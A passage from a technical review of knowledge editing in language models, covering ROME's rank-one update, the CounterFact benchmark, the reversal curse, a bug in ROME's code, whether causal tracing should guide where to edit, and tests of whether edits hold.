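$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $W'k = (3, 1)$, as required.

The output for the common key $(1, 0)$ moves by 0.4, and the output for the rare key $(0, 1)$ moves by 1.6. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix would give the update $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, which moves both outputs by 1.0. Over the five sampled keys, the squared changes add up to 3.2 with $C$ and 5 with the identity matrix. ROME therefore changes the outputs less in total, but changes the rare key's output more.

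In both cases the outputs move only in their first entry, the one that the edit had to raise. In general, a rank-one update moves the output for every key along the direction of $\Lambda$, by an amount that depends on the key. If an edit about the Space Needle spills over to a building with a similar key, it will therefore tend to push the output for that building towards Paris as well.

### The CounterFact dataset

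Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements. They wanted statements to which the model assigned low probability before editing, because earlier tests of editing methods had often used facts that the model already rated as fairly likely. The statements cover 20,391 subjects and 749 objects. The researchers built them from ParaRel, a collection of facts with handwritten sentence templates for each relation.

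One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The edit uses the sentence "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and one of the paraphrases is "Gazi University is headquartered in". The neighbouring subjects are other organisations in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. Meng and colleagues expected the keys for these subjects to lie close to the edited one.

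A record also contains openings for longer texts that don't directly prompt for the city, such as "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating". Two automatic measures score the edited model's continuations. Consistency compares their vocabulary with that of Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property, in this case being based in Glasgow. Fluency measures how varied their two- and three-word sequences are, so it falls when the model repeats itself.

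### The comparison of 2022

Meng and colleagues used 7,500 of these records to compare ROME with other ways of making a single edit to GPT-2 XL. Constrained fine-tuning limited the change in each weight to at most 0.0005. MEND uses a second network, trained beforehand, to convert the gradient from fine-tuning on a new fact into a small change to the weights. The table also includes the knowledge-neuron method of Dai and colleagues. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns, so it is low if any of them is low.

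| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

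Only ROME did well on all three tests. Training MEND on CounterFact made it generalise slightly better than ROME, but the model then ranked the new object above the right answer for nearly all the neighbours. The knowledge-neuron method hardly changed the answers. Dai and colleagues had developed it for BERT. Meng and colleagues ran another group's version for GPT models with the default settings, so tuning might have improved its score.

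The efficacy test is lenient, but ROME also outperformed constrained fine-tuning on a stricter measure, the margin by which the new object's probability exceeded the old one's. After a ROME edit, this margin averaged 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt and 62.7 on paraphrases, compared with 91.5 and 28.9 after constrained fine-tuning. The results were similar on 2,000 records with GPT-J, where ROME scored 99.9 on efficacy, 99.1 on paraphrases and 78.9 on neighbours, while plain fine-tuning scored only 10.3 on neighbours.

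On zsRE, an older question-answering test, a version of MEND trained on that test's own data handled paraphrases better than ROME. MEND also needs only about a tenth of a second per edit, although training it takes hours or days. The CounterFact figures showed that an editor could achieve both generalisation and specificity on two models that are now small and old, but they do not compare ROME with methods invented since.

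### What edited models write

Meng and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it would give Pierre Curie's field as medicine. The edited model then generated text saying that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy and astrophysics, close to its description before the edit. When they made the same edit with constrained fine-tuning, the field the model gave for Curie varied with the wording of the prompt. When they used MEND, the model also described Millikan as working in medicine.

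The first example shows generalisation, but also a risk. The edit specified only Curie's field, and the model added the colleague and the vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will generate plausible new claims without evidence.

In a human evaluation of ROME, 15 volunteers ranked texts about 50 false facts by consistency with the fact and by fluency. They were 1.8 times as likely to rank ROME's text above the constrained fine-tuned model's for consistency, but 1.3 times as likely to prefer the fine-tuned model's text for fluency. The automatic fluency measure did not show this difference, with nearly equal scores of 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning.

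One of the false facts made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana. When asked to continue a sentence about the language spoken in Tirana's twin city, the ROME-edited model wrote "the Chinese" and then drifted into China's economic slowdown and the falling yuan. All three raters judged this text the most consistent with the fact, but the constrained fine-tuned model's text the most fluent. The sample was small and the raters were unpaid volunteers, but the finding is a reason not to rely on a fluency measure that mainly detects repetition.

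### Edits work in one direction

The derivation explains why an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location need not change what the model says about Rome. $W$ returns the new value only for keys similar to the Eiffel Tower's, and a prompt that never names the tower may produce no such key. *But is it really in Rome* reports this pattern for every example its author tried. A model edited to place the tower in Rome still talked about the Colosseum when asked for a famous sight there, and still placed the tower in Paris when given prompts about Paris. After another edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model still answered French when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

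Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, using a benchmark that they have since run on newer models. One of their edits makes Paris the capital of England. They then ask the reverse questions, which are what the capital of England is and whether it is Paris. They kept only cases where the unedited model gave the original answer, here London, so that model scores zero on the reverse questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after ROME edits. In the edited direction, an answer counted as correct only if the new object was the model's first choice.

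| Model | Edited direction | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 98.0 | 3.6 | 31.9 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 99.8 | 0.3 | 31.3 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 98.1 | 0.3 | 35.7 |

The models may have done better on the yes-or-no questions because those, unlike the open questions, contain the name of the edited subject, Paris. The name can produce a key close to the edited one.

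The problem also affects methods other than ROME. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to infer that B is A, which researchers call the reversal curse. LLaMA-3 8B answered 0.3 per cent of the open reverse questions correctly after fine-tuning and 0.5 per cent after editing with MEND. When Xu and colleagues instead put the new fact in the prompt with worked examples, leaving the weights unchanged, the model answered 51.8 per cent correctly. So it can often reverse a fact in its prompt even when it cannot reverse one written into its weights.

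Edits may fail to carry over to related facts partly because of how a model represents relations. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models on a dataset of relational facts and found that a bilinear structure emerged in their activations. Editing a fact also changed the reverse fact and others that followed from it, but only in models with this structure.

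Changing the model's architecture does not seem to be enough to make an edit work in both directions. Diffusion language models fill in masked words anywhere in a text, so in principle they can predict the subject from the object as easily as the reverse. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that an update fitted to one key can still fail on the reverse question, and proposes an editing method that installs keys from both sides of the statement. In 2022, Meng and colleagues similarly advised making two edits in GPT models.

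### Mixed keys in the original code

ROME had another fault, which lay in the program and not in the mathematics. Researchers who used it found that a single edit occasionally wrecked the whole model, so that it repeated one word over and over and lost its other abilities. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced these "disabling edits" to a mismatch between the published formula and the released code. The formula uses the averaged key $k$ throughout. In some places, the code used $k^o$ instead, the key from the original prompt without any prefix:

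$$W' - W = \frac{(v - Wk^o)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{(C^{-1}k)^T k^o}$$

This version still makes $k^o$ return $v$, and as long as the two keys are similar, it does little harm. But the denominator in the correct formula, $(C^{-1}k)^T k$, is always positive, whereas the mixed one can come close to zero. In the two-dimensional example, let the key without a prefix be $k^o = (1, -0.2)$. The denominator is then $0.25 - 0.2 = 0.05$ instead of 1.25, and the update becomes

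$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 40 \\ 6 & 24 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output for the common key $(1, 0)$, which should have moved by 0.4, now moves by more than 11.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same fault and showed when it does harm. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for those that broke the model. The worst single edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 69 to about 26,000. In nearly all the damaging cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the very start of the prompt. Activations at the first token differ from those at every other position, probably in part because the first token can attend only to itself. Adding a prefix moves the subject away from that position, so the key with a prefix differs sharply from the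 key without one. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B avoid the problem because their input always begins with an extra marker. They broke in the same way when Yang and colleagues removed the marker.

Using the averaged key everywhere kept the highest perplexity in these cases below 71, but in GPT-2 XL only 5.2 per cent of the edits succeeded. This was because the test prompts began with the subject, which produced a key the edit had not been fitted to. When Yang and colleagues put a random prefix in front of the test prompts too, all the edits succeeded, but only 16.9 per cent carried over to paraphrases, compared with 41.9 per cent for ordinary edits.

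Gupta and colleagues named the corrected version r-ROME. After they made 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one in 97.9 per cent of cases, compared with 62.4 per cent under the original code. Damage still accumulated, and the score on neighbouring subjects was only 59.5. When they made each edit to a fresh copy of the model, the correction raised GPT-J's overall score from 89.3 to 92.2 but barely changed GPT-2 XL's, which went from 89.4 to 89.2. The faulty code had therefore not inflated ROME's results in the 2022 comparison, although averaging over thousands of edits had hidden the few that destroyed the model.

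## Whether the location of a fact tells you where to edit

Locate-then-edit methods rest on an inference: if a model stores a fact in a certain layer, that is the layer to edit. ROME's results seem to bear this out. It edits where average tracing effects peak, in the middle layers at the subject's last token, and nearly always succeeds. It also does better on average at that token than at others, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) note in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

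On average, the best layers for editing also match those found by tracing. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) applied r-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, at each layer of GPT-2 XL in turn. On all five of their datasets, edits succeeded most often at a layer between 15 and 19, close to the tracing peak that Meng and colleagues had found.

This agreement is weak evidence of where the model stores the fact, because ROME also works at most other layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, Hase and colleagues found an average success of 99 per cent at layer 6, the default. Success stayed above 96 per cent at every other layer they tested from layer 1 to layer 25, and dropped only at the last.

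### Tracing and editing the same facts

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. Their tracing effect at a layer is the share of the lost probability that returns when the MLP outputs of the five layers around it are restored, taken at whichever token gives the largest effect. They measured the success of an edit by a rewrite score,

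$$\frac{p'(o^*) - p(o^*)}{1 - p(o^*)}$$

where $p(o^*)$ and $p'(o^*)$ are the probabilities of the new object before and after the edit. A score of 1 means that the edit raised the probability as far as it could go.

If the inference held for single facts, facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite there. The correlation was −0.13, slightly in the wrong direction, and it was close to zero at most other layers. When the researchers used regression to predict the rewrite score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Together they explained 94.8 per cent, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

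Most of the variance in ROME's scores must come from the gap between the last layer and all the others, because ROME scored above 96 per cent at every other layer. The figure of 94.7 per cent therefore does not show that layer 6 is much better than layer 17, and it left little for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little where scores varied more. With constrained fine-tuning of a single layer, the choice of layer explained 75.6 per cent of the variance and tracing added 0.2 percentage points. For ROME's score on paraphrases, the layer explained 27.9 per cent and tracing added 2.4 points. Even that gain need not mean that tracing picks good layers. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for the edited prompt, paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, a larger tracing effect was associated with slightly worse edits at most layers.

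They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with the zsRE questions, and with a removal test that set activations to zero. They also looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Location should be most useful for choosing where to edit these facts, since the model appears to hold each one in one place, yet tracing added only 0.2 points.

### How averages can agree when single facts do not

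Suppose tracing points to layer 6 for seven facts and to layer 17 for three, and edits work for all ten facts at layer 6 but only nine at layer 17. On average, the tracing effect and the success of edits are both highest at layer 6. But using tracing to choose the layer for each fact would put three edits at layer 17, where edits work less often.

Edits in GPT-J also change facts that tracing places in other layers. ROME and MEMIT edit layers between 4 and 9, but tracing places many of the 652 facts elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Hase and colleagues suggest that the edits still work because every layer adds to the residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer can override what five or ten others supply. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The second paths that Hochman and colleagues found for most facts make this more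 plausible.

The traced location of a single fact can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a sentence calling it the most iconic structure in the city. These are only three prompts, but an editor has to pick a layer that works for all of them.

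Even a perfect method of locating each fact would usually improve edits only slightly over using one well-chosen layer for every fact. Datta and colleagues edited each fact at every layer, then compared the best layer for that fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. In GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, accuracy on the edited prompt was 100 per cent with individual layers and 98.7 per cent with one fixed layer. The gap was below three points in most other cases. It was wider on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where Gemma-3-12B reached 93.0 per cent with individual layers and 85.4 per cent with a fixed layer.

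The best layer to edit also depends on the aim. In GPT-2 XL, edits to the last layer disturbed other facts least, probably because they had little effect at all. Hase and colleagues found that editing later layers of GPT-J usually did less damage to the model's general description of the subject, although earlier layers were better on their other measures.

### Editing tasks closer to tracing

Tracing restores a true answer, whereas ROME inserts a false one, so perhaps the two tasks don't match. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four variants of the editing task, which the table shows for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the most variance that tracing explained beyond what the layer already explained, across ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of constrained fine-tuning.

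| Task | Aim of the edit | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard edit | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" likely even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

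Fact Forcing copies the set-up of causal tracing and is the only task where tracing helped noticeably. Even there, the gain reached about 3 points only with fine-tuning, and with ROME it was 0.3. The task also has no practical use, because nobody needs a model to answer questions about a subject hidden by noise. The result for Fact Erasure is stronger evidence against using a fact's location to decide where to edit, since knowing where a fact is should help most when the aim is to remove it.

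Researchers also often argue in the opposite direction. They edit a component, see the behaviour change, and conclude that the component held the behaviour. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning by searching for the best edit to a model's internal representations at a given location. In their example, edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as training the full model. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited component originally held the behaviour, unless edits optimised just as well at other locations fail.

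### Tests on newer models

Studies from 2026 mostly address the easier question of whether tracing finds good layers to edit on average. The answer varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.98 between tracing effects and edit success across the layers of LLaDA, a diffusion language model. In Dream, another diffusion language model, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effects had declined.

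*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) gives more support for using tracing to choose where to edit. In models that take spoken input, edits were better and more specific at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. The last word of the subject was the better place to edit in the text part of the model, as with ROME, but the first word was better in the audio part. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0 on one test of generalisation, against 70.9 for editing the last three layers. Choosing layers separately for each input raised this score to 76.3 but lowered the score on another generalisation test from 93.3 to 91.1.

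Datta and colleagues propose to choose the layer without tracing. For each layer $L$, they calculate the gradient of the model's error on the old fact and on the new one, and take the product of the two:

$$\phi_L = \sum_i g_L(\text{old fact}_i) \cdot g_L(\text{new fact}_i)$$

The method adds up each layer's score over a sample of facts and uses the layer with the highest total for every edit. A layer scores highly when small changes to its weights strongly affect both answers. In GPT-2 XL, layers chosen this way gave overall editing scores 1.94 per cent higher on average than layers chosen by tracing. The advantage was often larger in Gemma-3-12B. Tracing still did better than picking layers at random, so it has some value as a first guess for a whole model. However, it takes much longer to compute than the gradients.

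### Editing the stage that looks a fact up

Causal tracing may be the wrong way to locate a fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) object that it scores components only by their effect on the output, so it may favour components that turn a recalled fact into an answer over those that recall it. They looked instead for the "fact lookup" stage, the MLP layers that add information about the subject to the residual stream.

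One of their datasets lists 1,567 athletes and which of three sports each one plays. The researchers trained classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup stage. CounterFact has too many different answers for such classifiers, so they first found the components that act directly on the output, and then the MLPs that contribute most through those components.

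They then fine-tuned only the selected components, with a loss that rewarded the new answers and penalised changes to other facts and to ordinary text. Nearly every choice of components worked equally well on the original prompts, but results differed on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, edits to the lookup stage carried over to multiple-choice questions more often than any other edits, by a margin of more than 40 per cent. Edits to the lookup stage also held up best on multiple-choice questions for CounterFact.

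Hase and colleagues had scored edits by the probability of an answer after a prompt or a paraphrase of it, which can miss a difference that only shows in another format. But the two results do not contradict each other, because Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for all the athletes rather than locating each fact separately. They also fine-tuned the layers rather than using ROME.

Their own baselines limit the case for locating facts at all. In one experiment, they tried to make the model forget which athletes play basketball. The table shows how often it still gave the correct sport on multiple-choice questions.

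| Components trained | Correct sport still chosen |
|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 84.9% |
| All MLP layers | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 19.6% |
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 11.0% |

Training the whole model, without localising the fact, achieved most of the improvement over tracing. Training only the lookup stage still worked best, and it left the model's score on a general knowledge test slightly higher than training the whole model did (61.3 per cent against 59.5). Good localisation seems to help here, but using tracing to choose where to edit was much worse than not localising at all.

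### One mask that reverses many edits

If an edit can succeed in a layer that was not supplying the fact, the old fact may remain in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it. They tested this by looking for a small set of weights that all edits depend on.

Let $\hat{W}$ be a matrix after an edit. They multiply it, entry by entry, with a mask $K$ of ones and zeros:

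$$\hat{W} \odot K$$

A zero removes a weight and a one keeps it. The mask does not put any of the original weights back. Holmov and colleagues trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits, each with its own edited matrix, so that it could not specialise in any one of them. The training had three aims. The old object $o$ should become clearly more probable than the new object $o^*$, with

$$\log P(o) - \log P(o^*) \geq 3$$

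which makes it about 20 times as probable. The mask should remove at most 10 per cent of the weights, and the model's predictions should stay close to those of the unedited model.

They then applied the mask to edits it had not been trained on. An edit counts as reversed if the model again assigns a higher probability to the old object than to the new one. MEMIT changes several layers, but the mask covers only one of them.

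| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Unseen edits reversed | Same first choice as the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen-2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen-2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The unseen edits involved new facts but the same ten relations as in training. On ten other relations, the mask for ROME reversed 77 per cent of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 per cent in LLaMA-3.2.

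In GPT-2 XL, ROME had changed the weights that the mask removed only about a tenth as much, on average, as weights across the whole matrix. When the researchers instead removed the weights that each edit had changed most, they had to remove 30 per cent to reverse over 90 per cent of the edits. The trained mask concentrates on the weights for a few entries of the layer's output vector, and it removed 74.6 per cent of the weights for one of them.

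Holmov and colleagues also kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that the masked weights are necessary for edits to succeed, but this is too strong, since more than a third of the edits succeeded without them.

### Suppressed or erased

A mask that destroyed both the edit and everything the model knew about the subject might still leave the old object ahead about half the time, by chance. The 59 per cent reversal rate for new relations in LLaMA-3.2 is not far above that. Full recovery would give less than 100 per cent, because Meng and colleagues' figures imply that unedited GPT-2 XL prefers the old object in only about 78 per cent of CounterFact records. The samples differ, but a reversal rate of 82 per cent is roughly what full recovery would produce.

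The match with the unedited model's first choice is a second, stricter check, because the mask was not trained on these facts and so could not have learned their answers. But a match does not always show that the old fact came back. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the old object an average probability of only 4.5 per cent, so its first choice must often have been another word.

The results make it likely that the information behind the old answer usually survives somewhere in the edited model. ROME changes only one matrix, so any other layers that could supply the old answer still can. It is therefore fair to call the old fact "suppressed" in the model as a whole, even though the edit has replaced one of its entries.

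Holmov and colleagues also explain how the suppression works. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer raises the new object's score about 35 times as much as it raised the old object's score before the edit. Attention in later layers then contributes far more to the answer than usual, while the later MLPs behave much as before. The mask removes this extra contribution from attention. The researchers describe this as edits "hijacking" attention. The measurements fit that description, but the strength of the edit could also explain them. After the edit, the new object's average probability was 87 per cent, and any edit that strong would probably increase what attention carries from the subject to the end of the prompt.

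Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that how well an edit removes the old fact depends on which layers it changes. They trained classifiers to identify the correct sport from the model's activations for athletes whose facts they had not edited, then applied the classifiers to athletes whose facts they had edited. When they had fine-tuned the components chosen by causal tracing, the classifiers still detected the old sport in the early layers almost every time. In Gemma-7B, tracing had selected mainly later MLPs, and changing a layer cannot affect the activations in earlier layers. After edits to the lookup stage, the old sport was much harder to detect, and the new one appeared in earlier layers.

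The researchers also retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. If an edit had only hidden the old facts, this retraining might bring back those about the other half too. Models edited at the components chosen by tracing recovered up to 63 per cent of the answers, and those edited at the lookup stage about 20 per cent. Guessing among three sports would get about a third right, so the lower figure is no sign that the old facts survived. However, models edited by training all weights, or a random selection of them, recovered almost as few answers as those edited at the lookup stage. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7 per cent.

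Suppressing the old fact may be enough for someone who only wants to update an answer, although Holmov and colleagues suspect that suppression is why edits fail to carry over to implied facts. Suppression is inadequate for removing private or dangerous information, because a mask trained on unrelated edits can restore much of the old behaviour. Holmov and colleagues' evidence covers only ROME and MEMIT, while Guo and colleagues tested only fine-tuning. Neither study shows whether a ROME edit confined to the lookup stage would leave less of the old fact to recover.

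## Testing whether an edit holds

Suppose someone has edited a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris. The usual tests give the model a short prompt and check whether "Paris" has become more probable than "Seattle", or whether the model can match the expected answer token by token. But a user will ask a question in their own words and read whatever the model writes. A test plan for one edit should therefore check whether the model gives the new answer when it writes freely, whether unrelated facts stay the same, whether the old answer can come back, and whether facts that follow from the new one change too.

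### Let the model write its own answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built the QAEdit dataset to test edits in ordinary question answering. Its 19,249 questions come from three existing collections. One example is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with the answer Horacio Coppola. For each model, the researchers took only questions that it had answered wrongly, edited in the right answer and asked again. They started every edit from a fresh copy of the model.

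With the usual tests, six editing methods succeeded about 96 per cent of the time. In realistic question answering, they averaged 38.5 per cent with Llama-2-7b-chat, ranging from 61.1 per cent for a form of fine-tuning to 1.2 per cent for GRACE. Scores also fell on older datasets, so the new questions are not the main reason for the drop. On CounterFact, average success across three models fell from 96.5 to 55.7 per cent.

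The two ways of testing differ in four respects:

- **Added context.** The usual test gives the model exactly the question used for the edit. A realistic prompt puts instructions in front of it.
- **Feeding in the right answer.** Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". In the usual test, the program checks the model's first token, then supplies the correct one regardless and checks the next. This technique, called teacher forcing, keeps an early mistake from spoiling the rest. In realistic use, the model continues from its own tokens.
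- **Cutting the output.** The usual test stops the model at the length of the right answer, so nobody sees what it would have written next.
- **Partial credit.** The usual score is the share of tokens that match. Yang and colleagues instead had another language model judge whether the answer as a whole was right.

They introduced these changes separately on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b. The table arranges their results in sequence to show how success falls as the test becomes more realistic, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. WISE and GRACE leave the original weights unchanged and store new facts in an added memory.

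| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instructions added | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| No partial credit | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

ROME's score fell most in the last step, when the model had to end its answer by itself. Without instructions in the prompt, this step lowered scores even more, with fine-tuning falling from 100 per cent to 20.2. Some models kept repeating the right answer, while others went on to contradict it, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". These are different faults, since a model that repeats "Röntgen" has at least learned the name.

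Editing methods differ much more in the realistic test than their usual scores suggest. On CounterFact with Llama-3-8b, ROME fell only from 99.9 to 87.7 per cent, while GRACE fell from 100 to 0.8. Yang and colleagues attribute GRACE's failure mainly to wrong text after a correct answer. Their figures for QAEdit suggest a second cause, because adding instructions already cut GRACE's score from 99.8 to 41.2 per cent. GRACE seems to respond to little beyond the exact prompt used for the edit. Even in the usual test, it scored only 0.8 per cent on paraphrases of the CounterFact prompts. ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases 49.1 per cent of the time in the realistic test.

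To test the Paris edit, one should therefore ask about the Space Needle in several wordings, include the instructions the model will have in use, and read each answer to the end.

### Check neighbouring subjects and other properties

An edit that moves the Space Needle to another city should leave Pike Place Market in Seattle. ROME did well on CounterFact's prompts about neighbouring subjects, but those prompts only test the same relation for other subjects. A tester should also test other relations for the edited subject, for example by asking when the Space Needle opened.

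ROME's key depends on the subject's name and not on the question that follows, so editing one fact about a subject may also change the model's answers to other questions about it. *Precise Localization of Memories*, an anonymous conference submission, tests this on a dataset whose specificity questions nearly all ask about a different relation from the edited one. It measures how often the model gives the same answer to these questions as before the edit. After ROME edits, the rate was 37.4 per cent in GPT-J, 49.1 in LLaMA-2-7B and 41.9 in LLaMA-3-8B.

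In one example, ROME changed the actress Jean Smart's occupation from voice actor to cello teacher in LLaMA-2. The edited model then gave her birthplace as Hradec Kralove and her citizenship as Czech, which a test with other actors would not have revealed.

The same paper proposes a method, FiNE, that changes only about 20 neurons per fact. It scores each neuron $i$ by

$$c_i = q_i\,(W_U W_{proj})_{t,i}$$

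where $q_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for the vocabulary, and $t$ is a token of the old answer. The product is the amount that the neuron adds directly to that token's score. FiNE then adjusts the output weights of the highest-scoring neurons. In LLaMA-3-8B it changed about 81,000 weights, compared with 59 million for ROME, and 90.5 per cent of the answers about other properties stayed the same. The edited models wrote somewhat more repetitively than after ROME edits.

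The paper's control experiment suggests that most of this improvement over ROME comes from changing few weights, and only a little from locating the right ones. When FiNE edited randomly chosen neurons in LLaMA-3-8B, every edit still succeeded, and 84.1 per cent of the answers about other properties stayed the same. The choice of neurons mattered more for aliases. The edit carried over to other names for the subject in 89.6 per cent of cases with selected neurons, against 79.0 per cent with random ones.

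### Measure change, not correctness

Even with good questions, the scoring can hide damage. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) criticises comparing an edited model's answers with a fixed list of right ones. The model may have got those answers wrong before the edit, so its errors need not come from it. It may also give a right answer in other words, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". With teacher forcing, a model given "Massachusetts" is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

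A test of how common these problems are used 2,000 zsRE specificity questions and an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A second language model judged that only about 33 per cent of Llama's answers agreed with the dataset. Among those, Llama ranked every token of the expected wording first in 0.5 per cent of cases. Scoring token by token under teacher forcing gave 40.6 per cent for questions that Llama had answered correctly and 37.6 per cent for the others. Because this score barely depends on whether the model knows a fact, it is unlikely to show that an edit has destroyed that knowledge.

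The CounterFact test, by contrast, is too easy to pass. If the Paris edit makes the model output Tacoma as the location of Pike Place Market, the model still passes as long as it assigns Seattle a higher probability than Paris.

Liu and colleagues propose to compare the model with itself before the edit, without any list of right answers. Their simplest measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities at the end of a question $q$:

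$$D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(q) \,\|\, f_{\theta^*}(q)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta^*$ for the edited ones. The researchers use this divergence as a baseline and add measures based on how the model ranks possible tokens.

The divergence covers only the first token of the answer, so it also rises when the wording changes harmlessly from "Seattle" to "It is in Seattle". It works best for finding answers worth reading. For a single edit, a tester can save the original model's full answers to a few hundred questions and read the ones that change after the edit.

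### Try to bring the old answer back

An edit may pass these tests and still fail when the prompt mentions the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In their example, a ROME edit made Llama-3-8B-Instruct name Donald Trump as President of the United States, but the model named Biden again when the prompt began with the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

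They tried putting three kinds of text in front of the prompt. For the Space Needle, these would be a short encyclopaedia summary of Seattle, the word "Seattle" repeated several times, and the question "Is the Space Needle in Seattle?" The table shows how often the old answer returned in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as a percentage. PMET and AlphaEdit are later locate-then-edit methods.

| Method | Summary | Repetition | Question |
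|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 31 | 29 |
| MEND | 35 | 34 | 34 |
| ROME | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| PMET | 70 | 67 | 39 |
| AlphaEdit | 73 | 68 | 35 |

Xie and colleagues built the test by editing facts with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and keeping only prompts that had brought the old answer back, so these figures do not measure how often an ordinary edit fails. The failures do carry over between methods, however. AlphaEdit was not used to select the prompts, yet it failed on about 70 per cent of those with a summary or repetition. After MEMIT edits, the old answer returned more often in the larger of two models, for 66 to 79 per cent of the prompts in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct compared with 31 to 37 per cent in the 7B version.

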